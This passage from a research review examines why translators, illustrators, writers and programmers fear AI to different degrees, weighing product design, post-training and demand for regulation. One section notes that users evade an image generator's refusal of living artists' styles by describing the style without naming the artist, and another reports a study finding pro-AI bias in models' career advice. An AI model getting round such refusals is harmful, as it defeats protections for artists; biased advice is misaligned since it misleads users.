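| Size of output | A few lines | A finished change to a program | One sentence, or a draft of the whole document | A finished picture | Anything from a synonym to a long article |
| Place in the workflow | In the editor, as the programmer types | In the programmer's project, often in the background | In the translator's software | Usually outside the illustrator's software | In a separate window |
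| Usual customer | Programmer or employer | Programmer or employer | Translator or agency | Anyone, including the illustrator's clients | Anyone, including the writer's clients |
| Who checks | Programmer | Programmer | Translator, or nobody if the client accepts raw output | Whoever typed the prompt | Whoever typed the prompt |

Companies have rarely paid the people whose work trained any of these products, so the table leaves out payment and the option to refuse. The lack of payment helps explain why illustrators and authors resent AI, but it can't easily explain why one profession fears AI more than another.

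Judging by the other four choices, illustrators should be the most afraid, because anyone can get a complete picture from an image generator. Writers should come next, because clients can get articles from chatbots but many writers also use them for help. Translators and programmers should be the least afraid. The 2024 surveys, which asked programmers a different question, roughly fit this order, except that translators were as fearful as illustrators.

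### Translators had built-in tools and still feared replacement

One way to reconcile translators' fear with the hypothesis that product design drives the gap is to suppose that they fear the tools their clients use, not the software they work in. The same machine translation engine that suggests a sentence to a translator is also available to her client, who can paste the whole document into a web page. If that is the product translators fear, better software for translators would do little to reassure them.

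Translation software often serves the agency more than the translator. If a translator sees a machine suggestion beside each sentence, can ignore it, and still gets her full rate, the suggestion helps her. If the agency then halves her rate because the suggestions are there, as some agencies did when they introduced post-editing, she has good reason to fear the tool even though her screen looks the same. The difference is in her contract, so changing the software would not remove it.

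Post-editors also have to answer for wording they mostly didn't choose. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. Doctors who got AI suggestions still made the final decision, while bankers had to explain the software's loan decisions to customers. Lee and colleagues argue that workers' needs depend on whether the system supports, makes or directs decisions, and on who remains accountable for them. None of the 16 was a translator, but a post-editor seems to be somewhere between the doctor and the banker, because she can overrule the machine, though at the lower rate she can't afford to do it often.

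Built-in tools therefore don't prevent fear. A narrower version of the hypothesis, that people fear tools someone else buys in order to pay them less, fits translators better.

### Programmers moved from completion to agents

Programmers offer a more direct test, because their main tool used to suggest lines of code and now returns finished changes. If the size of the output affects how threatened people feel, programmers' fear should have risen.

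The spread of coding agents has probably made programmers more worried, but the evidence is thin. The share of programmers who saw a threat to their job in Stack Overflow's survey rose only slightly between 2024 and 2025. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, trace the wide use of agents to an improvement in reliability in November 2025, after that year's survey. Programmers gave more worried answers in 2026, but in other surveys that asked different questions.

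Some programmers were also worried before agents arrived. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which 24% of programmers thought AI code generators posed at least some threat to their current job security, and about half saw a future threat. In *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2023), one programmer said of GitHub Copilot, then mainly a completion tool, "It started as a co-pilot, but now it's the pilot". So even a tool that mainly suggests code can seem like a replacement.

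Handing over whole tasks changes the job. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the steps people took with and without AI. Two people working without AI took matching steps 84% of the time. The match with unaided workers was 77% for people who used AI for a single step, but only 40% for people who handed over the entire task, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging. Using AI for one step also sped people up by 24%, while handing over the task slowed them down by 18%. The slowdown may have disappeared since then, because agents have improved a great deal.

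Programmers have largely stayed in charge of their work. Ververs and colleagues studied blog posts by four well-known programmers who adopted agents early in 2025, then surveyed programmers in 2026. Agents took part in far more of the work in 2026, but people were still accountable for it. Programmers also have a good deal of say over how much they delegate. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents and found that the independence they gave an agent varied far more between developers than between kinds of work. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, people accepted less independence from AI where they were responsible for the outcome. Translators who post-edit rarely have this choice. This may be why larger outputs have not alarmed programmers as much as translators, although some programmers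 told Wu and colleagues that their employers press them to use agents.

Most of Wu and colleagues' respondents (83%) said agents had lightened their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities, such as reviewing code they hadn't written, very or extremely demanding. Developers who found supervision harder tended to be more concerned that agents would reduce demand for people in roles like theirs, and so did those whose agents failed more often. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that programmers fear agents because agents deliver finished work, since the people whose agents failed most should then have been the least worried.

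One possible reason is that they expect employers to buy agents even if the agents work badly. Another is that people who are tired of the work agree with any gloomy statement about it. The survey ran once, in August and September 2026, and included only people who use agents, so it can't show how the move from completion to agents changed anyone's fear. The move also combined two changes, a new design and better models.

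Agents may soon also resemble image generators in that the programmer's client can use them. In November 2026, Adobe (2026) previewed a tool that turns a design into a working app or website. If the hypothesis is right, freelancers who build simple websites should become worried before programmers who maintain a bank's systems.

### What 1,250 professionals said about their tools

Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 people about AI at work, separately from its interviews with 80,508 Claude users. An automated interviewer talked to each person for 10 to 15 minutes. The sample had 1,000 people from a general mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work, mostly writers and visual artists. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworking sites, but all had another main job.

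Of the people interviewed, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed something different, with 47% of tasks involving augmentation and 49% automation. Anthropic suggests several reasons for the mismatch:

- The people interviewed may differ from Claude's users in general.
- People may rework the output after the chat ends, so the record looks more automated than the work was.
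- They may use other companies' products for other tasks.
- They may describe their habits inaccurately.
- They may experience as collaboration what looks like delegation in the record.

The mismatch could also arise because the interviews count people and the records count tasks. Suppose 65 people use AI only for augmentation, 10 tasks a week each, and 35 use it only for automation, 20 tasks a week each. Augmentation then makes up 650 of 1,350 tasks, or 48%, almost the figure in Anthropic's records, even though everyone described their own use accurately. Until someone compares interviews and records from the same people, the gap is weak evidence that workers misjudge how much they delegate.

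The interviews show that people can like a tool and also fear it. In the general sample, 86% said AI saved them time and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work, but 55% were anxious about its effect on their future. Among the creatives, 97% said it saved time and 68% said it improved their work, while 70% mentioned trying to manage how their peers judged them for using it. Visual artists and game developers reported both high satisfaction and high worry.

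The 97% figure covers only creatives who use AI. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, 99% of 378 artists disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. The researchers handed out flyers at an artists' convention, while Anthropic found people on crowdworking sites who were willing to talk to an AI about AI. The two methods probably attracted different kinds of artists, and illustrators as a whole likely fall somewhere between the two samples.

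People who save time with AI may still be uneasy because it takes over the parts of the job they enjoy. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well. Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom. The researchers also asked 197 developers what kind of AI system they would design for the same tasks. The developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination, whereas the workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical.

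In an Anthropic interview that illustrates the hypothesis, a creative director said that a product photographer who used to cost $2,000 a day no longer got the work, and that "my gain is another creative's loss". AI is a helpful tool to the director, but to the photographer it is a product that delivers finished pictures to a client. The tool's design was the same for both, so the fear depends on who uses it and whose work it replaces.

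Anthropic doesn't report whether the people who described their use of AI as automation were more anxious than the rest, but it has released the transcripts, so other researchers could check. One interpreter in the sample expected AI to replace most interpreters and was already preparing to change careers, but one person's view can't be generalized to translators and interpreters as a whole.

### Promises by makers of creative software

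Some makers of creative software have promised to keep generative AI out of their products. In August 2024, the company behind Procreate, a drawing app for the iPad, promised that "we're never going there", and its chief executive, James Cuda, said he didn't like what AI was doing to artists, Fortune (2024) reported. Procreate's *AI is not our future* also says the company has no access to its users' art. QuadSpinner makes a similar promise about Gaea, a program for designing landscapes, in its *Statement on Generative AI*.

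These promises deal with consent, so an illustrator who draws in Procreate knows that the company isn't using her sketches to train a model. But her publisher can still use an image generator instead of hiring her. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) describes a 2024 survey in which 75% of creative industry executives thought generative AI would eliminate, reduce or merge jobs in the industry. If the hypothesis is right, Procreate's promise should make illustrators less resentful but not much less afraid for their income.

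Adobe, which makes Photoshop, has also tried to reassure artists while adding a great deal of AI to its tools. In *Adobe doesn’t want to force AI down your throat*, Natalie Fear (2026) interviewed an Adobe vice president and noted that the company was still saying AI is "not meant to replace your creativity", as it had two years earlier, although its tools had changed. In November 2026 Adobe expanded an agent that takes projects "from idea to finished work". Users can approve the agent's plan before it starts or let it run on its own. Adobe also previewed agents that keep working while the user is away.

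Adobe's product now fits both halves of the hypothesis. An illustrator can use it to change only one part of a picture. Adobe also advertises it to people at every level of experience, so the illustrator's client can use it to get a finished picture.

Adobe's promises about consent have become harder to judge too. Its Firefly studio now includes models from OpenAI, Google and ByteDance, and Creative Bloq's *Adobe Firefly was supposed to be the safe AI option* questions whether it still is for artists. After The New York Times banned Photoshop, Foley (2026), in *After the NYT Photoshop ban, there's an obvious way for Adobe*, called for Adobe to recover trust by adding a switch that turns the AI off. A switch would give artists control over their own software, but again not over what their clients use.

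### Experiments that vary the design

Experiments can separate a tool's design from everything else that differs between professions, which surveys can't do, by giving similar people different versions of a tool. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) used written scenarios, asking 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague. In some versions the worker asked for help, and in others the helper offered it unasked. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

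Workers felt more threatened by help they hadn't asked for. With ChatGPT, the average threat score was 2.70 for unrequested help and 2.37 for requested help. The gap was larger with a human colleague (2.83 and 1.83), and requested help was less threatening from a colleague than from ChatGPT.

A second experiment, with 571 workers, comes closer to testing the hypothesis. An AI add-on for PowerPoint either waited for a request, offered help, or had already produced a draft presentation.

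| What the AI did | Average threat score | Willingness to accept the help |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for the worker to ask | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Offered to help | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Delivered a draft unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

In Harari and Amir's experiment, workers found AI help more threatening when they hadn't asked for it, though the effect was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. A delivered draft was no more threatening than an offer. This suggests that control over the tool matters more than the size of its output, which fits the contrast between programmers who choose how to use agents and translators whose agencies choose for them. But the experiment measured threat to people's self-image, not fear of losing a job. The AI also gave its draft to the worker in every version, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a client gets it.

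Experiments on writing have found that larger AI outputs can weaken people's feeling that a text is their own. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites research in which paragraph-long suggestions reduced this feeling more than single sentences did, and found that people felt more ownership when they wrote longer prompts. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI help lowered ownership scores by 1.03 and 0.85 points, and personalising the help restored 0.43 points. But a writer can feel less ownership of a text without expecting to lose work.

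*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the wording of descriptions of AI and asked people, before and after they saw them, whether AI would put human experts out of a job. The experiment did not vary a product's design, and the question measures society-wide worry. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026), a survey that separates several kinds of threat, recommends repeating the study with different types of tool, such as copilots and systems that automate a whole workflow.

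None of these experiments compares professions. To do so, researchers could show working translators, illustrators, writers and programmers a description of a new AI product for their trade. They would randomly vary whether the product gives suggestions or finished work, and whether the company sells it to the workers or to their clients, while keeping the quality of the output the same. Each participant would then estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that AI will cut their income in the next two years.

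If the hypothesis is right, people in every profession should be more afraid of the product sold to clients. If product design also explains the gap between professions, translators and programmers who read equivalent descriptions should be about equally afraid. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 560 people for each type of customer in each profession, or roughly 4,500 in total, assuming answers have a standard deviation of 30 points.

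A short description may not outweigh years of experience with real clients, so a trial at a translation agency would be more convincing. The agency could give one group of translators machine drafts they are free to ignore, at the full rate. A second group would have to start from the drafts at the full rate, and a third would have to start from them at a reduced rate. If only the third group became more afraid of AI, the fear would be about pay, and redesigning the software would do little to reduce it.

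## Whether post-training drives the gap

An AI system's output depends on its training, while product design determines who receives that output. A company first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Post-training then turns this model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. It also shapes what the model is good at, how it writes and what it refuses to do.

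Post-training could affect fear by making a model able to do more of someone's work. It could also change only how capable the model seems, for example by giving it a bland style that hides some of its ability. A survey answer doesn't show which of these effects it reflects.

### Learning from preferences and from tests

In preference training, people choose between a chatbot's answers. For example, the chatbot might write two versions of a letter of apology to a customer, and a person picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. It then adjusts the chatbot to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

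For tasks with checkable results, a program can replace the reward model. For example, the model tries 100 times to fix the shop website that charges the wrong price when a customer enters two discount codes, and software tests every attempt. If 12 attempts pass, training makes the steps in those 12 more likely, and the next round starts from a slightly better model. Nobody has to judge the attempts, so the company can run this very often. The model can also become better than any human rater, which is harder when it learns only from people's choices. Training with a reward model and training with a program are both forms of reinforcement learning, which means training by reward.

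### Checkable results and programmers

If models improve fastest where a program can check the result, programmers face the fastest-improving competition and should be the most afraid.

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) estimated how easily companies could train AI on each occupation's tasks in this way. They used a language model to rate 17,951 O\*NET tasks. Tasks that need a body, such as laying bricks, scored zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight questions, and the index rescales the average to 0–100 using the formula (average − 1)/9 × 100. The scores below are invented to show how the index works.

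| Question | Fix the discount fault | Write a chapter of a novel |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program verify the result? | 10 | 2 |
| Can software cheaply simulate the setting? | 9 | 4 |
| Is the necessary information available in digital form? | 8 | 5 |
| Is each task much like the last? | 5 | 2 |
| Does the task need few decisions in sequence? | 6 | 3 |
| Is feedback frequent and specific? | 9 | 3 |
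| Can software operate the tools? | 10 | 9 |
| Is there a concrete product to grade? | 9 | 8 |
| Average | 8.25 | 4.5 |
| Index | 81 | 39 |

In the real ratings, computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average of any group, at 56.1. Counting only tasks that can be done on a computer, writers and editors had above-average exposure on the 2023 benchmark but below-average trainability scores. Ordinary exposure scores differ little between these trades. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) puts creative writers and translators at 0.88 and programmers at 0.94.

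Training a model to check text is much easier than training it to write. Proofreaders score 75.5, second only to data entry keyers among 894 occupations. This might be bad news for translators who post-edit, since much of their work is finding errors in a draft. Translation itself is probably harder to train this way than code, because a sentence has many good translations and no program can confirm that one of them is right.

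The index is an imperfect measure of checkable rewards. Verification counts for only an eighth of the score, which is why the invented novel chapter still gets 39. Language models did all the rating, although three models from different companies ranked occupations almost identically. Every programmer gets the same score, so the index can't explain why the losses so far have fallen on the youngest. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say the index doesn't predict employment, which also depends on the cost of training and on how much demand grows as prices fall.

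The link between checkable rewards and capability is fairly strong, and it fits programmers' top score for observed exposure. No survey has tested whether that capability causes fear, so this step is an inference. The timing partly fits, since programmers gave more worried answers in 2026, after coding agents became more reliable, but it can't explain why translators were so much more afraid than programmers in 2024. Checkable results may also have kept programmers calm, because they can run the same tests, catch the agent's mistakes and stay in charge of the work.

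### The house style and writers

Chatbots tend to write smooth, polite and rather predictable prose. Preference training is a plausible cause, because a reward model trained on many people's choices should favour writing that few of them dislike. Professional writers who mostly see this style may conclude that AI can't do their job.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI writing with experts' writing, both when the model keeps its usual style and when further training removes it. They paid 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini got the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style.

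The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Fine-tuning is extra post-training on a chosen set of examples. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passages that the writers and models had to emulate out of the training data.

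The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The table gives the odds ratios (above 1 favours AI) and the approximate share of choices that went to AI.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
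| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to the author's style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the vote shares. If AI gets 74% of the votes, the odds of choosing AI are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human are 1/2.85. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8.1. The percentages for prompted AI come from reversing this calculation.

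Fine-tuning removed many of the signs that AI had written the text. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained about 16% of the trained writers' dislike of detectable text before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. If self-published authors use similar fine-tuned models, the detector-based count of AI-heavy novels on Amazon is too low.

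The experiment shows that the house style isn't a fixed limit on what models can write, at least over 450 words. It doesn't show that preference training causes the style, because it didn't compare models before and after that stage. It also didn't test whether models can write a plot that holds together, which a novel needs. The median cost of $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for a human to write 100,000 words, leaves out the editing needed to turn raw output into a book.

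General readers, who buy most books, were also less bothered by the house style. They slightly preferred the quality of the prompted AI passages even before any fine-tuning, possibly because the people whose choices shape chatbots have tastes closer to theirs than to a trained novelist's. In a New York Times quiz that the researchers cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. Writers who are reassured by their own low opinion of chatbot prose may therefore be misjudging how most book buyers would see it. A known name still offers some protection, because these readers didn't see who had written what.

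*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) offers the closest evidence on fear, but it is a follow-up that seems to draw on the same 28 writers, so it isn't an independent replication. The trained writers preferred human prose in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted AI, while 62% preferred the fine-tuned AI.

The researchers then interviewed 21 of the writers and told them that AI had written passages they had chosen. One was "pretty horrified", and another began to doubt their own grasp of language. Almost all were worried that AI could imitate literary voices, and several worried about livelihoods, especially those of authors trying to publish a first book. One was calmer, arguing that readers like to have a name attached to creative work.

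These reactions suggest that the house style had reassured some writers. But the interviewers didn't measure fear before the reveal, and the shock of having misjudged the passages is hard to separate from fear of losing income. The style also can't have reassured novelists much, since in spring 2025, when chatbots still wrote this way, 85% of those in Collett's survey expected AI to reduce their income. Reassurance from the style is a better explanation for the calm of early 2023.

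### Refused styles and illustrators

Some image generators refuse to imitate living artists, which could ease illustrators' complaint about imitation. In March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator for ChatGPT along with *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the generator's abilities and safety measures. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, the addendum describes a refusal when a user asks for an image in the style of a living artist.

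The rule had large gaps. OpenAI blocked artists' names but allowed the styles of studios, so users could still ask for Studio Ghibli pictures, though ChatGPT sometimes refused those too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. Users can also avoid a block on names by describing the style, for example by asking for a squirrel in flat, bright colours with big round eyes instead of a Chris Haughton squirrel.

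Only part of this protection comes from post-training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes separate programs that check the request before the generator starts and the picture before the user sees it. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) says the newer generator's safeguards rest on the same foundations. These filters operate outside the model, so they belong to product design as much as to training.

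Writers had less protection of this kind. The researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o used OpenAI's own paid service, and their training examples contained requests for passages in the style of a named living author. In the same year, OpenAI was blocking living artists' names in its image generator.

Refusals probably do little to reduce illustrators' fear for their income. A publisher that wants a cheap picture of a fox in a raincoat doesn't need to name an artist in the prompt. Most artists in the convention survey never used generative AI at work, so few would have seen a refusal. No study seems to have asked artists whether refusals make them feel safer.

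### What chatbots tell worried workers

Preference training may also teach chatbots to reassure people, since most raters probably prefer a kind answer to a bleak one. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes a lecturer who asked GPT-4 whether it would take their job and was told that AI was "not likely to replace the heart of your job". This is a single answer from an old model, and the lecturer wasn't in any of the four trades.

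The headline of Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (August 2026) suggests the opposite tone, but the article, also published as Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, contains no answer from ChatGPT. It contrasts the chatbot's supposed prediction with a poll by Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross. The article is evidence about job losses that have already happened, not about what chatbots say.

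Dixon had the polling company YouGov survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026 about their experience since 2023. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI, roughly 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% had received a promotion they linked to AI. Between 3% and 4% weren't sure, so about as many people were unsure whether they had lost a job to AI as said they had.

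The 3% is probably too low as a measure of all losses, because everyone in the sample had a job, so it left out a translator who had lost her work and hadn't found more. The question also fits freelancers badly. Dixon notes that workers often can't know whether AI caused a loss. Even so, 3% is far below the 20% average chance that Hartley and colleagues' respondents gave of losing a job to AI in the next two years. Either losses are about to speed up or those estimates partly reflect worry.

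Systematic studies of chatbots' answers have asked a slightly different question. Business Today's *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?* (2026) reports that economists asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to rate how exposed jobs are to AI, and that the models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that are both mental and physical. A worker might therefore get a gloomier answer from one chatbot than from another.

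*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models by asking for ranked lists of five recommendations, and AI appeared in 61% of the career lists. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 7.5 percentage points more than for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%. An illustrator who asks what to do next may get an overly optimistic picture of a career in AI, which could make her own trade look worse or make losing it less frightening. The study didn't compare models before and after post-training, so the bias may come from the text the models first learned from.

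Even if chatbots have a consistent tone, it may not change people's minds much. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their views changed very little. Menon and Zhang showed 2,440 American adults forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people only slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People's views about their own trade could be easier or harder to change than their policy views or their anxiety about job loss.

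Few people seem to express fear about jobs to chatbots. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations, of which 6.8% touched on AI's effect on work. A language model judged the user's attitude to be optimistic in 63% of those and pessimistic in 2%. These percentages count conversations rather than people, and people who are deeply worried about AI are less likely to chat with it.

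A reassuring tone from chatbots is unlikely to explain much of the gap between professions. It could do so only if chatbots reassured some trades more than others, or if some trades asked much more often. Programmers use AI the most, so the tone could have calmed them more than illustrators, but workers who use AI are more afraid for their own jobs than those who don't.

### What a direct test would require

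Researchers could test the effect of tone cheaply by asking the main chatbots "Is my job safe?" several hundred times each as a translator, an illustrator, a novelist and a programmer. Raters who aren't told which profession or chatbot is involved would then score how reassuring each answer is. If the answers were equally reassuring for all four professions, tone could contribute to the gap only if some professions ask more often than others. The researchers could then randomly give working members of each profession a reassuring, neutral or blunt answer and ask them to estimate their chance of losing income to AI, as in the proposed experiment on product design.

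Testing how training affects capability is harder because it requires models that differ only in post-training. Researchers could make several versions of one openly available model, such as one with extra training on code that passes tests and one fine-tuned to remove the model's usual style. Members of each profession would use a randomly assigned version for a few weeks, and researchers would ask them for the same estimate before and after.

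Independent experts would grade the work from each version without knowing which version produced it. If fear rose along with the grades, people would be responding to what the model can do, but if it rose when only the style had changed, they would be responding to how the model seems. Measuring each person twice would also cut the number of people needed to detect a 5-point difference from about 560 to about 290 per version in each profession, if their answers before and after correlate at 0.7.

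## How perceived threat turns into demand for AI regulation

Workers who fear AI may ask governments to protect them. If governments respond to the loudest requests, the rules may depend more on fear than on exposure. The argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. People ask for protection in proportion to the threat they perceive to their own jobs.
2. Perceived threat follows exposure only loosely.
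3. Regulation will therefore protect the most fearful trades rather than the most exposed ones.

This argument implies that illustrators and translators would get protection, while programmers, who have the highest observed exposure, would get little. It also relies on the unstated assumption that governments give frightened people what they ask for.

### Whether fear for one's own job creates demand

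The clearest evidence that personal fear leads people to demand government action comes from a Spanish survey that predates ChatGPT. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 3,100 people and asked roughly 1,000 of them how new technology at work would affect their own job prospects. They also asked whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of technology at work, and whether it should spend more on unemployment benefits and social services.

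On a scale from 0 to 100, support for slowing technology was 28 points higher among the most worried people than among the least worried people with similar backgrounds. Worried people were no more supportive of higher spending on benefits or social services. Gallego and colleagues used each person's tasks to estimate how easily technology could replace them. People at the highest risk were about 10 points more supportive of slowing technology than people at the lowest risk. When the researchers took worry into account, that gap halved, and what remained could be due to chance. Risk therefore seemed to change people's politics mainly by worrying them.

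To test whether worry was a cause, the researchers asked a random part of the sample three neutral questions about technology at work before asking about policy. These respondents were somewhat more willing to slow technology down than the rest, but again no keener on benefits. Still, among respondents who weren't asked such questions first, fewer than 5% wanted slower adoption and 66% wanted faster adoption.

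A newer experiment comes closer to the situation of translators and programmers today. Anelli and others showed workers a video of a language model doing the core task they performed most often in their occupation (described in Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*). The video affected workers' support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

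Expecting to lose from AI doesn't seem to make people want more redistribution either. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found in a British survey that 24% of workers expected to lose from AI and 10% expected to gain. The two groups supported redistribution about equally but disagreed about immigration and about investment in education and training. Workers' expectations depended partly on their occupation's exposure to AI, but also on their education, gender, age and employment sector. This agrees with the American surveys, in which fear rose only slightly with exposure.

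By contrast, *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviewed studies of older technologies and found that most of them linked risk to support for redistribution or unemployment benefits. The few experiments found much weaker effects. Frightened workers probably want limits on the technology more reliably than they want financial help.

### Worry about other people's jobs

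People can also want regulation without fearing for their own jobs. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

Using ChatGPT did not change people's fear for their own jobs. The ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. But they supported government-funded retraining more and placed themselves further to the political left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that using AI made people optimistic for themselves but concerned about others who might lose out.

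If this also holds for people who use AI at work every day, programmers should want fewer limits on AI than illustrators, who rarely use it, even if both groups are equally afraid. But the effects of half an hour with an early chatbot are weak evidence of what a year spent directing coding agents would do. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* cautions that people may see more risk to their own jobs as companies use AI more widely.

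General worry about AI also predicts demand for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between invented AI policies shown in pairs. Each policy favoured either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Policies that favoured safety won roughly 56% of the time, compared with 44% for policies that favoured innovation. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally.

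Occupation made no significant difference to support for regulation. This seems to count against the idea that the demand comes mainly from trades whose workers fear AI, but the survey could compare only broad groups of workers. Fewer than 80,000 Americans work as interpreters or translators, so a sample of 2,012 American adults would on average include fewer than one.

In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either an invented political statement about AI and automation or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse working conditions raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

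| | What the study varied or compared | Support for slowing or limiting technology | Support for redistribution or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego and colleagues, Spain | Most and least worried about their own job | 28 points higher among the most worried | No reliable difference |
| Anelli and others, 2025 | Watching AI do one's own core task | Changed | Unchanged |
| Green and colleagues, Britain | Expecting to lose or gain from AI | Not given | About equal |
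| Haslberger and colleagues, UK | Using ChatGPT for office tasks | 7 to 10 points lower | Possibly slightly higher |
| Battiston and colleagues, three countries | Reading a pessimistic statement | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |

People may be less willing to protect workers if they benefit as customers from lower prices. Readers who sympathise with translators, for example, may still welcome cheaper books. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to weigh changes in jobs against changes in prices, and found that prices mattered at least as much as jobs.

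According to Northeastern University, Americans and Canadians of all parties prefer retraining to any other response to AI job losses. But when Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians, people who believed AI replaces workers' skills and harms consumers were more likely to prefer policies that delay job losses to ones that help workers adapt.

Retraining also means different things in the four trades. A programmer can learn to direct AI agents and keep the same job title, while a literary translator who retrains has probably stopped translating.

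### Workers attached to more than their pay

People who love their work may want protection that money can't replace. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

Respondents rated the importance of nine aspects of work, and Jacobs used eight of them to group workers by what they rated highest. A third mainly valued the work itself, including its purpose and the chance to learn, 26% valued pay and benefits, 23% valued the company of others and 17% valued status. When ratings tied, Jacobs assigned the person to the motive that fewer workers rated that highly. About a third of the classified workers had such a tie, so some people in the other groups rated pay as highly as their own group's motive.

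These motives varied little by occupation or income. The work itself came first for 38% of professionals, 34% of managers, 33% of craft workers and 31% of service and sales workers, and for 32% to 34% of people at every income level. This weakens the idea that illustrators and novelists are unusually attached to their work, although the survey data can't be used to compare the four trades, because the international classification of occupations counts all four as "professionals".

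Jacobs uses a simple model to show why replacing lost wages may not be enough:

T = M + (W − O)/α

T is the yearly payment that would just persuade someone to give up their job, and M is their pay. W is the non-monetary value they get from the job, O is the non-monetary value they would get outside it, and α is how much each extra pound matters to them. Suppose a translator earns £30,000 and, pay aside, translating is worth £6,000 a year more to her than whatever she would do instead. T is then £36,000, so a benefit that replaces her whole salary leaves her £6,000 a year worse off.

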